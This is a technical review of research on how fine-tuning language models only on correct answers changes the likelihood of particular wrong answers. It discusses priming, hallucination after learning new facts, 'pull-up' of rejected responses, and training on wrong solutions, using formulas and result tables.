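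### Tracking a single misplaced word

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured the likelihood of wrong answers. They had a language model write 1,320 short texts, each containing one of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" or "electrician". One text claims that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. In a separate experiment for each text, they inserted it into an otherwise normal training run, then gave the model prompts on the same theme but otherwise unrelated to the text, such as the beginning of a sentence about the colour of sand.

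Their measure, the priming score, is the average over these test prompts of

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{test prompt})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{keyword} \mid \text{test prompt})}$$

A score above one means that the keyword became more likely, on average, where it doesn't belong. Because the keyword comes directly after the test prompt, a memorised opening can't inflate the result. After training on the text about joy, the model described polluted water as often a muddy brown, but possibly vermilion. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as countries or jobs, which fits the idea that the influence depends on similarity. The pattern appeared after only three presentations of a text, spaced twenty updates apart.

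The best predictor of priming was how surprising the keyword was in its own text before training. When the model had given the keyword a probability below about one in a thousand there, training on the text usually made it more likely in other contexts. Above that level, there was little priming. The relationship held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. It isn't a result of measuring priming as a ratio, because 110 texts shared each keyword, and their scores all started from the same probabilities on the test prompts.

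The error signal in a single step cannot explain this threshold, because it is practically the same for a keyword with a probability of one in a thousand (0.999) as for one with a probability of one in a hundred thousand (0.99999). Sun and colleagues instead considered that learning the rarer keyword requires a far larger rise in its probability over the whole run, and that more of this rise might spill over. In PaLM-2, the texts that the model memorised faster over the first five steps caused more priming, but in Llama and Gemma they did not. The researchers say they still do not know the mechanism.

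To test whether surprise causes the spread, they also rewrote the 48 texts that caused the most priming, introducing the odd claim gradually so that the keyword was less surprising. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in the other two models, although the models still learned the original claim.

Surprise alone may not be enough to make a learned detail spread to other answers, however. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a model that learned a false date for the arrival of mammals on Earth, 79 million years ago. The number 79 then turned up in its answers about how fast mammals run and how far they travel. Training on randomly jumbled facts caused significantly less of this, even though jumbled sentences are full of unexpected words.

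These experiments show that training on something else can make a particular wrong answer more likely, as Ren and Sutherland's hypothesis requires. But many of the training texts were false or fantastical, so the experiments don't show how far training on correct answers has the same effect.

### Training on true answers and counting the errors

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on only correct answers to factual questions, such as where a place is located. They then tested it on other questions that it had to answer from memory. Before training, they sorted the facts by how well the model knew them. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, taking its most likely answer and sixteen random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was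 correct.

| Facts used for training | Test accuracy, stopped early | Test accuracy after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| All reliably known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

After 50 epochs of training on unknown facts, the model correctly answered 55.8% of the questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and most of the drop in accuracy came after it had fitted them.

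The top row shows that repeating correct answers many times need not do harm. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' threshold, since the model already assigns a high probability to answers it has learned.

As Ren and Sutherland say, this study is consistent with their hypothesis, but Gekhman and colleagues measured only whether answers were correct, not how likely any particular wrong answer became. They favour a different explanation, in which training on unknown facts teaches the model a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge doesn't support. Accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations, because they differ in which wrong answers the model should give. If training on an answer makes the model more likely to give it to other questions, the new errors should often be answers from the training set, whereas a model that has learned to guess could give any wrong answer.

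One of their results fits the guessing explanation somewhat better. The harm extended to types of question absent from the training data, so learning where one thing is located could make the model worse at naming who founded another, even though a place name is an unlikely answer to a question about a founder. But the effect was smaller on those questions, which leaves room for both explanations. In a straight-line fit, going from no unknown facts to a training set made up entirely of fitted unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 8 points on the trained types of question and 3 points on the others.

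Evidence on the content of the answers partly supports the opposite view. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses that accompanied unfamiliar examples in training. The models could be imitating the general form of those responses as well as their content, so this finding is also compatible with a learned habit.

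A trained response also seems to have spread when Gekhman and colleagues tried a remedy. They took a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those with "I don't know". When they stopped training early, the model declined to answer 41% of the test questions and got 61.8% of the rest right. It therefore answered about 36% of all questions correctly, compared with 43% for the model trained on the original answers. It made far fewer false statements, but given the drop in correct answers, "I don't know" had probably spread to some questions it could have answered.

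Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found that training on more correct answers can reduce accuracy even when the model sees each one only once. They fine-tuned five LLaMA models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for a single epoch on true answers to questions about locations. Accuracy peaked at 240 training examples, and models trained on 1,920 did up to 14% worse. Accuracy also depended on how well the model already knew the facts. With 1,920 examples, LLaMA-3-8B scored 45.5% after training on facts it had never completed correctly and 57.5% after training on moderately familiar facts.

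Besides accuracy, Ye and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning moved the model's token probabilities. The distance first shrank with more training data and then grew sharply, especially when the model recalled the training facts poorly. This measure reflects the likelihood of wrong answers more directly than an error rate does, but it combines the changes in ten tokens at a time and doesn't show which wrong answers became more likely.

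Two studies suggest that a model can learn its training data without much of this spread. Ye and colleagues could undo up to 90% of the parameter updates, starting with the parameters that had changed most, without lowering accuracy on the training or test questions. Sun and colleagues discarded only the largest 8% of updates in PaLM-2. The model still learned the inserted texts, but the median priming score fell by 96%.

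## What happened to wrong answers in the experiments?

Four studies have trained a model only on correct or preferred responses and tracked the probability of particular wrong or rejected ones. In three of them, the wrong or rejected responses became more likely. In the fourth, which used a separate set of test questions, the probability of the most likely wrong answer fell slightly. All four papers show these changes mainly as curves, so the direction of each change is clearer than its size.

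### Chat replies and school mathematics

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model with no earlier training as an assistant, on the preferred replies in the Anthropic-HH dataset. For each batch of examples, they recorded the log-likelihood of both the preferred and the rejected replies. Both log-likelihoods rose together, and the rejected replies were sometimes more likely than the preferred ones.

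Hong and colleagues ran SFT for one epoch, so every batch contained conversations that were new to the model. Training software normally computes the log-likelihoods just before it updates the model on a batch. If theirs did, the model had not yet trained on either reply in a pair when they measured it. The curves would then show how well the model predicted assistant replies in general. The log-likelihoods of both kinds of reply would rise together, because both answer the same message in much the same manner. Hong and colleagues partly accept this reading, since they also take the rise as a sign that SFT was adapting the model to dialogue, as intended.

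Pang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on Llama-2-70B-chat, which was already an assistant. The model wrote 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems from GSM8K, the set of school math problems that includes the one about Natalia's clips. The researchers added human-written solutions so that every problem had at least one correct solution. They sorted the solutions into correct and wrong by their final answers, then formed up to ten pairs per problem, each with one correct and one wrong solution, for a total of 55,000 to 60,000 pairs.

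SFT on the correct solutions alone made the wrong ones more likely too, and the two likelihood curves stayed close. The closeness is unsurprising, because the same model wrote nearly all the solutions and probably gave both kinds similar likelihoods from the start. The rise is more informative, and it did not depend on carefully matched pairs. The procedure paired correct and wrong solutions in list order, so the two in a pair could differ from the first sentence. But the training data included up to ten correct solutions per problem, so a wrong solution could easily share a long opening with a correct one outside its own pair.

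In a second run, Pang and colleagues trained the model only on human-written solutions to the same problems, and tracked the same model-written solutions as before. The correct ones became barely more likely, and the gap between correct and wrong was slightly larger than in the first run, so the wrong ones must have ended up less likely than in that run. Both training sets covered the same problems and reached the same answers, so the difference probably comes from the wording. Training on the model's own solutions reinforces its usual phrasing, which its correct and wrong solutions share.

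### Training a model on its own samples

The rise in the first of these runs is more surprising than it looks, because purely on-policy training should at first have the opposite effect on the average wrong answer. The probabilities of all responses to a question always sum to one, so the sum cannot change when the parameters change:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y P(y \mid x) = 0$$

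Let g be the part of the first sum that comes from correct responses. The part that comes from wrong responses must then be −g. If researchers sample responses from the model and train it on the correct ones, the parameters move, on average, in the direction of g. For a small step, the average change in the log-likelihood of the model's wrong responses is proportional to

$$g \cdot (-g) = -\lVert g \rVert^2$$

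Some wrong responses can become more likely, but the average change in likelihood across wrong responses, weighted by how often the model gives each one, is never positive. This holds even when wrong responses share openings with correct ones. If an opening usually leads to errors, most solutions that begin with it fail the check, so it rarely appears in the training data.

The result holds for one small step of ordinary gradient descent on one question, with samples drawn exactly in proportion to the model's probabilities. Pang and colleagues' experiments differed in several ways. Their method allowed up to 5,000 updates on a fixed set of solutions to thousands of problems, so the solutions gradually stopped being samples from the current model, and training on one problem could affect the model's answers to others.

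They also sampled at a temperature of 0.8. Temperature controls how random the sampling is, and a value below 1 picks likely tokens more often than the model's own probabilities would. Training on these samples makes the model favour those tokens more strongly. Wrong solutions sampled at the same temperature also consist largely of likely tokens, so they can gain probability too.

An easy way to test this explanation is to train a second copy of the model on the same number of its own solutions without checking the answers. If wrong solutions rose about as much in that run, most of the rise would not be due to training only on correct answers.

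### Multiple-choice answers to new questions

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, looked at questions outside the training set. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model without assistant training, on ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. One question asks what a flower can become. The correct answer is "a fruit", and the other options are "a leaf", "a stem" and "a branch". They trained the model on 6,615 questions, each paired only with its correct answer, in a single pass of about 830 updates.

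They then measured the log-likelihood of several kinds of text as answers to test questions, divided by the number of characters:

| Text given as the answer | Trained on correct answers | Trained on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Rises | Falls |
| Likeliest wrong option | Falls only slightly | Rises clearly |
| Answer to another ARC question | Falls | Rises, but less |
| Text from an unrelated test | Falls | Falls |

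The last column describes a second copy of the model, trained on the same kind of questions, each paired with a randomly chosen wrong option. Both copies learned to answer science questions with a short phrase, so the format alone cannot explain why correct answers rose in one and fell in the other. The copies had also learned something about the difference between right and wrong options that carried over to new questions.

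This experiment found no pull-up in the narrow sense. Hamdan and Yuret stress that the likeliest wrong option became only slightly less likely, which they see as the main weakness of training on correct answers alone. Their measure may exaggerate this weakness. ARC questions have up to four wrong options, and if the researchers picked the likeliest one again at each measurement, another would have replaced it whenever it fell far enough. The typical wrong option could then have fallen further than the curve suggests.

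### Corrected versions of the model's own mistakes

Lin and Han tracked wrong solutions that were unusually close to the correct ones. They built their pairs in three stages:

1. Qwen3-8B, with its extended reasoning mode turned off, attempted problems from the English part of DAPO-Math-17k, a mathematics dataset. They kept the attempts with a wrong final answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, corrected each attempt. Its instructions were to keep whatever was right, replace the faulty reasoning, and imitate the smaller model's vocabulary, formatting and sentence structure, so that the result would pass for the smaller model's own work. They discarded corrections whose final answer was still wrong.
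3. They discarded the pair if the change ratio, the share of the corrected solution that did not overlap with the original, was above 0.6.

In the clips problem, the correct solution has 20 tokens, counting each word, number and symbol as one. It shares 16 of them with the wrong solution, so the change ratio is 0.2, although only the first five tokens come before the fork.

The corrections are also not always small. Lin and Han tried other limits on the change ratio with a set of 6,171 wrong solutions. A limit of 0.5 left 1,998 pairs and a limit of 0.7 left 3,646, so about 45% of the corrected solutions at the looser limit were more than half new. They note that a high change ratio indicates an early mistake, presumably because more of the later text then has to change. Their statement that the two solutions in a pair share the vast majority of their tokens is much more accurate for some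 pairs than for others.

Even so, Qwen3-8B predicted the corrected solutions well. In a sample of 1,000 pairs below the 0.6 limit, the average perplexity of the corrected solution was 1.60, or a typical token probability of about 0.63. Among pairs above the limit, it was 1.95, or a probability of about 0.51.

Lin and Han then trained Qwen3-8B on about 4,000 corrected solutions for two epochs, or roughly 250 updates. They compared ordinary SFT with a second positive-only loss, which they call Reward-SFT:

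$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y^+)\big), \qquad r(y) = 0.1 \times \log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here r is the implicit reward, P_start is the probability under the model before training, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between zero and one. The strength of the training signal is proportional to 1 − σ(r). This factor, which SFT lacks, is one half at the start of training and approaches zero as the correct solution becomes much more likely than it was.

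The implicit reward of the correct solutions kept climbing under SFT and levelled off under Reward-SFT. The reward of the wrong solutions rose above zero under both losses, although neither loss included them. Wrong solutions can therefore become more likely even when training largely stops pushing up the correct ones once they have gained enough.

Each reward is only a tenth of the change in log-likelihood because of the factor of 0.1. A reward of 1 means the log-likelihood has risen by 10, so the response has become about 22,000 times as likely.

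### Why these pairs favour a rise

In ordinary RFT, openings that usually lead to mistakes are rare in the training data. They were common in Lin and Han's training set, because every corrected solution was derived from a failed attempt and kept as much of its text as possible. When the mistake came late, training directly raised the probability of a long opening that had led the model to a wrong answer. The argument that the average wrong response cannot become more likely does not apply here, because the training solutions are not samples from the model.

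The effect of a long opening also appears in the gradients. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses two responses that are identical except for their last token. Let A be the gradient of the log-likelihood of everything before that token, and let b+ and b− be the gradients for the two different last tokens. One small step of SFT on the correct response then changes the log-likelihood of the wrong one in proportion to

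$$(A + b^+) \cdot (A + b^-) = \lVert A \rVert^2 + A \cdot (b^+ + b^-) + b^+ \cdot b^-$$

The first term is never negative and usually grows as the shared opening gets longer. The last term, where the two final tokens compete directly, does not grow with it. The middle term can have either sign, so the wrong answer is likely, but not certain, to become more probable. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* applies the same gradients to training that instead widens the margin between the two responses. It finds that a long shared opening makes their probabilities more likely to rise or fall together there too.

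The way Lin and Han sampled the wrong solutions may have added to the rise. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and, at each position, chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 80% of the probability. The wrong solutions therefore contained few unlikely tokens, and the corrections kept much of their text. As with the Llama model, training on the corrections may have strengthened the model's general preference for likely tokens.

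### Why the results differ

The designs differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for the one result that points in the other direction.

| | OPT-350M | Llama-2-70B-chat | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Conversation | School mathematics | School science | Harder mathematics |
| Training responses | Preferred replies | Mostly the model's own correct solutions | Correct options | Corrected versions of the model's own errors |
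| Wrong responses tracked | Rejected replies | The model's own wrong solutions | Likeliest wrong option | The errors before correction |
| Questions | Training | Training | Test | Training |
| Epochs | 1 | Probably under 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Score | Average per token | Whole response | Average per character | Whole response, compared with the start |
| Wrong responses | Rise | Rise | Fall slightly | Rise |

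How similar the responses are probably matters a lot. Two long solutions to the same problem can share hundreds of tokens, while "a fruit" and "a leaf" share only one, and "table salt" and "salt water" start with different words. For the Mistral model, a shared prefix could contribute almost nothing. The rejected replies in the OPT experiment probably had little shared prefix either, yet they became more likely.

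On a training question, SFT directly trains the model to produce the opening that a wrong solution shares with the correct one. The Mistral experiment used test questions, which have no training responses, so any change in an answer's likelihood had to carry over from other questions. The experiment therefore excluded the most direct way for a wrong answer to become more likely. The model may also have had little to learn about the answer format, because Hamdan and Yuret's standard test prompt begins with 25 other questions and their correct answers. If they used this prompt for the likelihoods too, it would have removed much of the general gain that the OPT model probably made.

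The length of training is a weaker explanation. Ren and Sutherland found that rejected replies rose early and fell later, so a short run might capture only the rise. The three runs in which wrong responses rose each went through their data at most about twice, and longer training might have reversed the trend. But wrong responses fell slightly in the Mistral run, which was just as short. The number of epochs is also a poor guide to how much a model has trained on each question. The Llama model could train on up to ten correct solutions to the same problem in a single epoch, whereas the Qwen model trained on one solution twice.

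Log-likelihoods averaged per token or per character make the sizes of these changes hard to compare. If a 300-token solution gains 0.05 in log-likelihood per token, its total log-likelihood rises by 15 and it becomes more than three million times as likely, yet the curve hardly moves on a per-token graph. Likewise, a drop of 0.05 per character for "table salt", which has ten characters counting the space, lowers its total log-likelihood by 0.5 and cuts its probability by about 40%. The small fall that Hamdan and Yuret report could therefore be substantial for answers this short.

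Dividing log-likelihood by length can turn a rise into a fall for an average over many responses, though not for a single response. Without the division, long responses dominate the average. If one long solution gains 20 in total log-likelihood and nine short ones lose 1 each, the average rises even though nine of the ten responses became less likely.

### Separating pull-up from learning the format

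Wrong responses may become more likely during positive-only training because they resemble the correct answer to the same question. Alternatively, training may teach a format and style that nearly all responses share, such as the "Final answer" line that Pang and colleagues requested in their prompt. The model would then give higher probability to any solution written that way, right or wrong, and the rise would be weak evidence about its tendency to make a particular mistake.

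One way to tell these apart is to sample wrong solutions to every problem before training, then train on the correct solutions to a random half of the problems. Wrong solutions to the other half can gain only what carries over from one problem to another, which is mostly format and style. The part that comes from training on the problem's own correct answer is then

$$\text{rise in } \log P(y^-) \text{ on trained problems} \;-\; \text{rise in } \log P(y^-) \text{ on held-out problems}$$

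If the log-likelihood of wrong solutions rose by 12 on the trained problems and by 9 on the others, three quarters of the rise would come from general adaptation. Researchers could then test whether closeness matters by comparing near misses with more distant errors on the trained problems. If it does, the near misses should rise more in log-likelihood.

Hong and colleagues had no such control, and they used a model that had not been trained as an assistant, which made general adaptation especially likely. Pang and colleagues' run on human-written solutions is a partial control. It suggests that style matters, but it changed all of the training text, including the openings that correct and wrong solutions could share.

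Lin and Han also lacked such a control, although their results are otherwise the clearest example of pull-up. Reward-SFT cannot serve as one, because it used the same corrected solutions as SFT and would teach the same format. To compare accuracy, they also trained Qwen3-8B on its own correct solutions and, separately, on complete solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tracking the same wrong solutions in those two runs would show how much of the rise depends on how closely the corrected solutions resemble the wrong ones.

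Of the four, only Hamdan and Yuret had good controls. They tracked irrelevant answers and also trained a copy of the model on wrong options. But they tested short answers to new questions, where a near miss shares little text with the correct answer.

Ren and Sutherland, whose experiments on chat replies had the most thorough controls, found a modest effect of similarity. Ren concludes that early SFT raises the probability of many similar replies "regardless of their subtle alignment properties". If so, much of the early rise in the probability of rejected replies was general adaptation. Similarity could matter more in long mathematical solutions, because a wrong solution can match a correct one almost word for word until the mistake.

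## When does a likelier wrong answer mean more mistakes?

A model's error rate on a question is the total probability of all its wrong responses. One of those responses can become much more likely while the total barely changes or falls. Whether the model makes more mistakes depends mostly on how training changes the odds at the fork, where the correct and wrong responses diverge, and on which other responses lose probability.

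### From one wrong response to the error rate

Any single response of realistic length is too improbable to matter by itself, so its rise is useful only as a sign of what has happened to similar errors. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all wrong responses, but a sample can stand in for them. Suppose researchers sample wrong responses from the model before training, in exact proportion to its probabilities. After training, they work out how many times as likely each one has become. On average, over many samples, these ratios give the change in the error rate:

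$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{wrong})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{wrong})} = \text{average of } \frac{P_{\text{after}}(y)}{P_{\text{before}}(y)}$$

This works because each wrong response appears in the sample in proportion to its old probability, which is also the denominator of its ratio. The two cancel, leaving the sum of the new probabilities.

The formula also limits how far the likelihood of such a sample can rise. If the model gets a question wrong half the time, its error rate can at most double, so the average ratio cannot exceed 2. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average, so the average log-likelihood of these wrong responses can rise by at most ln 2, or about 0.7. Any rise in that average would mean the model makes more mistakes on the question.

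A fall in the average log-likelihood of sampled errors would not prove that the model makes fewer mistakes. If half of the sampled errors became 100 times less likely and the other half became 1.99 times as likely, the average would fall by about 2, but the error rate would stay the same.

In the experiments that found pull-up in mathematics, Pang and colleagues and Lin and Han both sampled wrong responses at temperatures below 1, so the samples did not exactly follow the model's distribution. The same measurement would have been much more informative about mistakes at a temperature of 1.

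### The fork and the source of the gained probability

In the earlier example about Natalia's clips, training raised the probability of a shared prefix from 0.10 to 0.40. The right ending went from 0.30 to 0.50 given that prefix, and the whole response ending in 144 went from 0.05 to 0.14. To turn this into an accuracy, count every other ending of the prefix as wrong. The result then depends on how often the model's other responses, which begin differently, are correct:

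| Share of other responses that are correct | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.57 | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.56 |
| 20% | 0.03 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.21 | 0.20 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.32 |

The same near miss becomes nearly three times as likely in both rows, but accuracy falls slightly in one and rises by half in the other.

More generally, let h be the probability of the prefix, c the chance of a correct answer after it, and q the chance of a correct answer after any other opening. If h' and c' are the values after training and q stays the same, then

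$$\text{change in accuracy} = h'(c' - c) + (h' - h)(c - q)$$

The first term is the improvement after the prefix, here 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. The second is the effect of shifting probability to this prefix from other openings. It is −0.09 if those openings led to the right answer 60% of the time, and +0.03 if they did so 20% of the time. In this example, accuracy falls only if that rate was above about 57%.

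Training on many problems would probably change q as well. If the other responses went from 60% to 65% correct, accuracy would end at 0.59 instead of 0.56.

The number of mistakes also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Many systems take the most likely token at each position instead of sampling, so only the ranking at the fork matters. If we treat each ending as a single choice, the wrong ending leads by 0.50 to 0.30 before training, and the right one leads by 0.50 to 0.35 afterwards. A model that starts with this prefix would switch from the wrong answer to the right one, even though the response ending in 144 became more likely.

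Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 30,000 star-shaped graphs, each with two branches leading from the centre. The model is given the connections and must write the path from the centre to a given end point. In one graph, one branch from node 8 runs through 3, 10 and 1, the other runs through 17, 14 and 13, and the task is to get from 8 to 13. Success depends almost entirely on the first node after 8, because once the model has written it, it can copy the rest of the branch.

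According to Setlur and colleagues, SFT first teaches the model to write out one of the two branches, but not to check which one leads to the end point. At that stage, the model solves about half of new graphs. The paper does not report the probability of the wrong path, but it must also be about 50%, and it presumably started near zero. Both paths gained probability from sequences that were not valid paths, so a wrong answer became far more likely while accuracy rose. After that, accuracy can improve only if the model learns to choose correctly at the fork.

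In ordinary text, it is harder to know which responses lose probability. If training mainly concentrates probability on responses that were already likely, it should help where those responses tend to be right. *When are likely answers right?* (2026) compared the log-probabilities of answers with their correctness across several datasets. The correlation was stronger where the model was more accurate, and its direction depended on the dataset. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, higher-probability answers from models without assistant training were often less likely to be correct. Because these correlations were calculated across different questions, some may only reflect that models are more confident on easy questions.

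### Two runs with the same training data

Lin and Han's experiments allow a rough test of the link between pull-up and mistakes. Wrong solutions became more likely under both SFT and Reward-SFT, the loss based on implicit reward. On separate math tests, however, average accuracy rose under SFT and fell under Reward-SFT:

| Test | Before training | SFT | Reward-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 22.0% | 29.3% | 20.0% |
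| AIME25 | 19.3% | 24.7% | 16.7% |
| AMC23 | 66.5% | 67.3% | 60.5% |
| Math500 | 82.8% | 84.8% | 83.0% |
| Minerva | 37.9% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.3% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| Average | 46.8% | 50.5% | 45.3% |

Lin and Han blame pull-up for the fall in accuracy under Reward-SFT. But SFT also produced pull-up, and it raised accuracy on all six tests, so pull-up alone cannot be the cause. Their explanation could still be right if Reward-SFT improved the odds at the fork less than SFT did. To show that, they would need to compare how the margin between correct and wrong solutions changed in the two runs, which they do not discuss.

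Another possible cause is that Reward-SFT stopped learning too early. By the time the log-likelihood of a correct solution has risen by 20, the training signal from that solution has fallen to about a quarter of its initial strength. Lin and Han warn that this kind of saturation may end training prematurely, but they are discussing a related loss that also uses wrong solutions. When they adjusted that loss to delay saturation, average accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.1%.

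The learning rates may also have differed. Lin and Han used 5 × 10^−6 for SFT and 1 × 10^−6 for their own method, but gave no figure for Reward-SFT. If they used the lower rate for Reward-SFT, the model took smaller training steps than it did with SFT.

Learning too little would explain why accuracy failed to rise, but not why it fell below its starting value. Training also changed the Reward-SFT model, whose accuracy at finding winning moves in the game Connect Four rose from 10.9% to 35.2%, compared with 14.1% under SFT.

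The fall may be partly chance, because it comes entirely from three small competition tests: AIME24, AIME25 and AMC23. The 6-point drop on AMC23 amounts to two or three of its 40 problems, and the drop on each AIME test amounts to less than one of its 30. Lin and Han averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which reduces the noise from sampling but not the effect of luck in a single training run or in which problems a small test includes.

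The best evidence for their view is that adding a term to the Reward-SFT loss that makes wrong solutions less likely raised average accuracy from 45.3% to 51.5%. Using the wrong solutions in training clearly helped. But the term also directly changes the odds at the fork, so the gain does not show that the rise in the probability of wrong solutions had been causing the mistakes.

Lin and Han also ran SFT on two other sets of correct solutions:

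| Solutions used for SFT | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 46.8% | 18.6% |
| Complete solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.0% | 18.0% |
| The model's own correct solutions | 47.3% | 18.0% |
| Corrected versions of its wrong solutions | 50.5% | 19.9% |

Training on the corrected solutions worked best on both models, even though those solutions share the most text with actual errors. This suggests that similarity to wrong answers is not the main cause of mistakes. Lin and Han attribute the large drop after training on Gemini's solutions to how much they differed from the model's own writing. The comparison is imperfect because the corrected solutions also cover problems the model had just failed, while its own correct solutions cover problems it can already solve.

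A more direct test would sample new solutions to the training problems after each run and count the final answers. In the problem about rectangles on a grid of dots, for instance, researchers could count how often the model answers 100 instead of 36. The count would include every wording of the same mistake, whereas the likelihood of one solution covers only that solution's wording.

### Correct answers that rest on faulty steps

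Positive-only training can also cause mistakes when the training solutions contain faulty steps but pass a check of their final answer. SFT then directly raises the likelihood of those steps, whereas in pull-up the error becomes more likely without being in the training data.

Setlur and colleagues studied this problem in school and competition mathematics. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B on new problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then had it write its own solutions to the same problems. Training the original model on the correct ones worked as well as doubling the number of problems and solutions from the larger models.

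Setlur and colleagues kept the number of problems at 8,000 or 16,000 and increased the number of correct solutions from 10,000 to 128,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on the school math problems in GSM8K it fell. They suspected the cause was faulty steps that the checker had missed. In their explanation, the model learns to connect a faulty step with the correct step that happens to follow it, which works on the training problem but causes mistakes on new ones.

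To test this, they searched the model's wrong solutions for faulty steps after which it usually failed, and inserted these steps at random points in the correct solutions. In one example, Carl has 16 marbles and gets 25 more from his mother. The solution calculates 16 + 12 = 28, doesn't use the result, and then correctly adds 16 and 25 to get 41.

Every altered solution still ended with the right answer, but the model trained on them did worse than the model that wrote the originals. A further round of training that contrasted good and bad steps then raised accuracy by more than 6%.

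This shows that faulty steps can do harm, but not how much harm they do in ordinary data. The steps were chosen because they usually lead to failure, and were inserted at random, so they are probably more disruptive than the errors a model makes on its way to a right answer. The decline on GSM8K could also come partly from training on many similar solutions to the same problems.

In another experiment, the researchers filtered out the half of the solutions with the least promising steps, and training on the rest worked better than ordinary RFT. That supports their explanation, although the remaining data also included useful parts of wrong solutions.

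Faulty steps could therefore also explain a drop in accuracy after positive-only training. Lin and Han's corrected solutions could contain them too, since the filter checked only the final answers.

### Training on wrong solutions

Two studies from 2026 ran SFT only on solutions with wrong final answers, which by design makes wrong solutions more likely. If likelier wrong solutions always led to more mistakes, accuracy should have collapsed.

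Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, had Qwen3-8B write solutions to math problems and sorted them by their final answers. They then trained copies of other models on equal numbers of correct or wrong solutions. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost exactly as much in mathematics from the wrong ones, and far more on tests of general reasoning:

| Tests | Before training | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions |
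|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.95% | 53.51% | 53.48% |
| General reasoning | 44.49% | 51.44% | 66.19% |

In mathematics, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 4.5 points higher when trained on correct solutions, but the 32-billion-parameter model scored 2.1 points higher when trained on wrong ones. Tian and colleagues think the variety of errors keeps the model from overfitting to a narrow style of solution.

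However, many of these solutions may not have been very wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the errors in 3,660 of the wrong math solutions and labelled 2,599 of them "Evaluation System". It found only 195 logical errors and 27 calculation errors. If the label means what its name suggests, most of the solutions failed because of how the checker scored them rather than because of their reasoning.

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, found a similar result with a different set of problems. Qwen3-4B wrote 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems, and 22,222 were correct and 25,778 wrong. Across four student models and two versions of the loss, models trained on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the math accuracy of those trained on the correct ones.

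Qwen3-4B-Base, a version of the model without assistant training, solved 13.1% of the training problems before SFT. After SFT on wrong solutions to those same problems, it solved 34.6% of them, compared with 36.4% after SFT on correct solutions.

Wrong solutions also helped when correct ones were scarce. Yu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 512 correct solutions, and it averaged 20.4% on five math tests. When they added five times as many wrong solutions, it averaged 26.4%. The benefit shrank as the number of correct solutions grew. Both runs lasted 15 epochs, so the run with wrong solutions also had about six times as many updates, which may account for part of the gain.

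Yu and colleagues argue that the students mainly learn how to reason step by step. They acknowledge that many of the wrong solutions were nearly correct. One wrong solution multiplies a long series of fractions in which most terms cancel. It uses the right method but starts one term too late, and gets 503/2 instead of 502.

The solutions averaged 1,337 tokens, and a slip like this may take up only a few of them. Most of a wrong solution's log-likelihood comes from steps that are also useful in correct solutions. Wrong solutions to the same problem probably also go wrong in different places, so training reinforces their sound steps more than any particular error. Likewise, when pull-up makes a long wrong solution more likely, the model may simply have become better at the solution's correct steps.

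This depends on the student having something to learn from the solutions. The blog post *SFT is bad RL* points out that SFT treats every example as if it had received the highest score. Copying flawed examples can therefore help a student whose own answers are worse, but a student that already does better should ignore them. In both studies, the solutions came from a model with more training in reasoning than most of the students had.

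Results with stronger models fit this account. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports fine-tuning GPT-4o in subject areas where it already answered 96% to 100% of questions correctly. Nearly every version trained on a significant amount of incorrect data did worse than the original, especially when the errors were subtle. Performance came close to the original only when at least 90% of the data was correct.

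Errors that follow a fixed pattern can also reduce accuracy. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K problems, with every answer in one group altered by the same rule. The training loss fell and settled, but accuracy on that group declined. A rise in wrong answers is therefore more worrying when they share the same mistake, such as doubling instead of halving, than when their mistakes differ.

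## How do negative examples hold wrong answers down?

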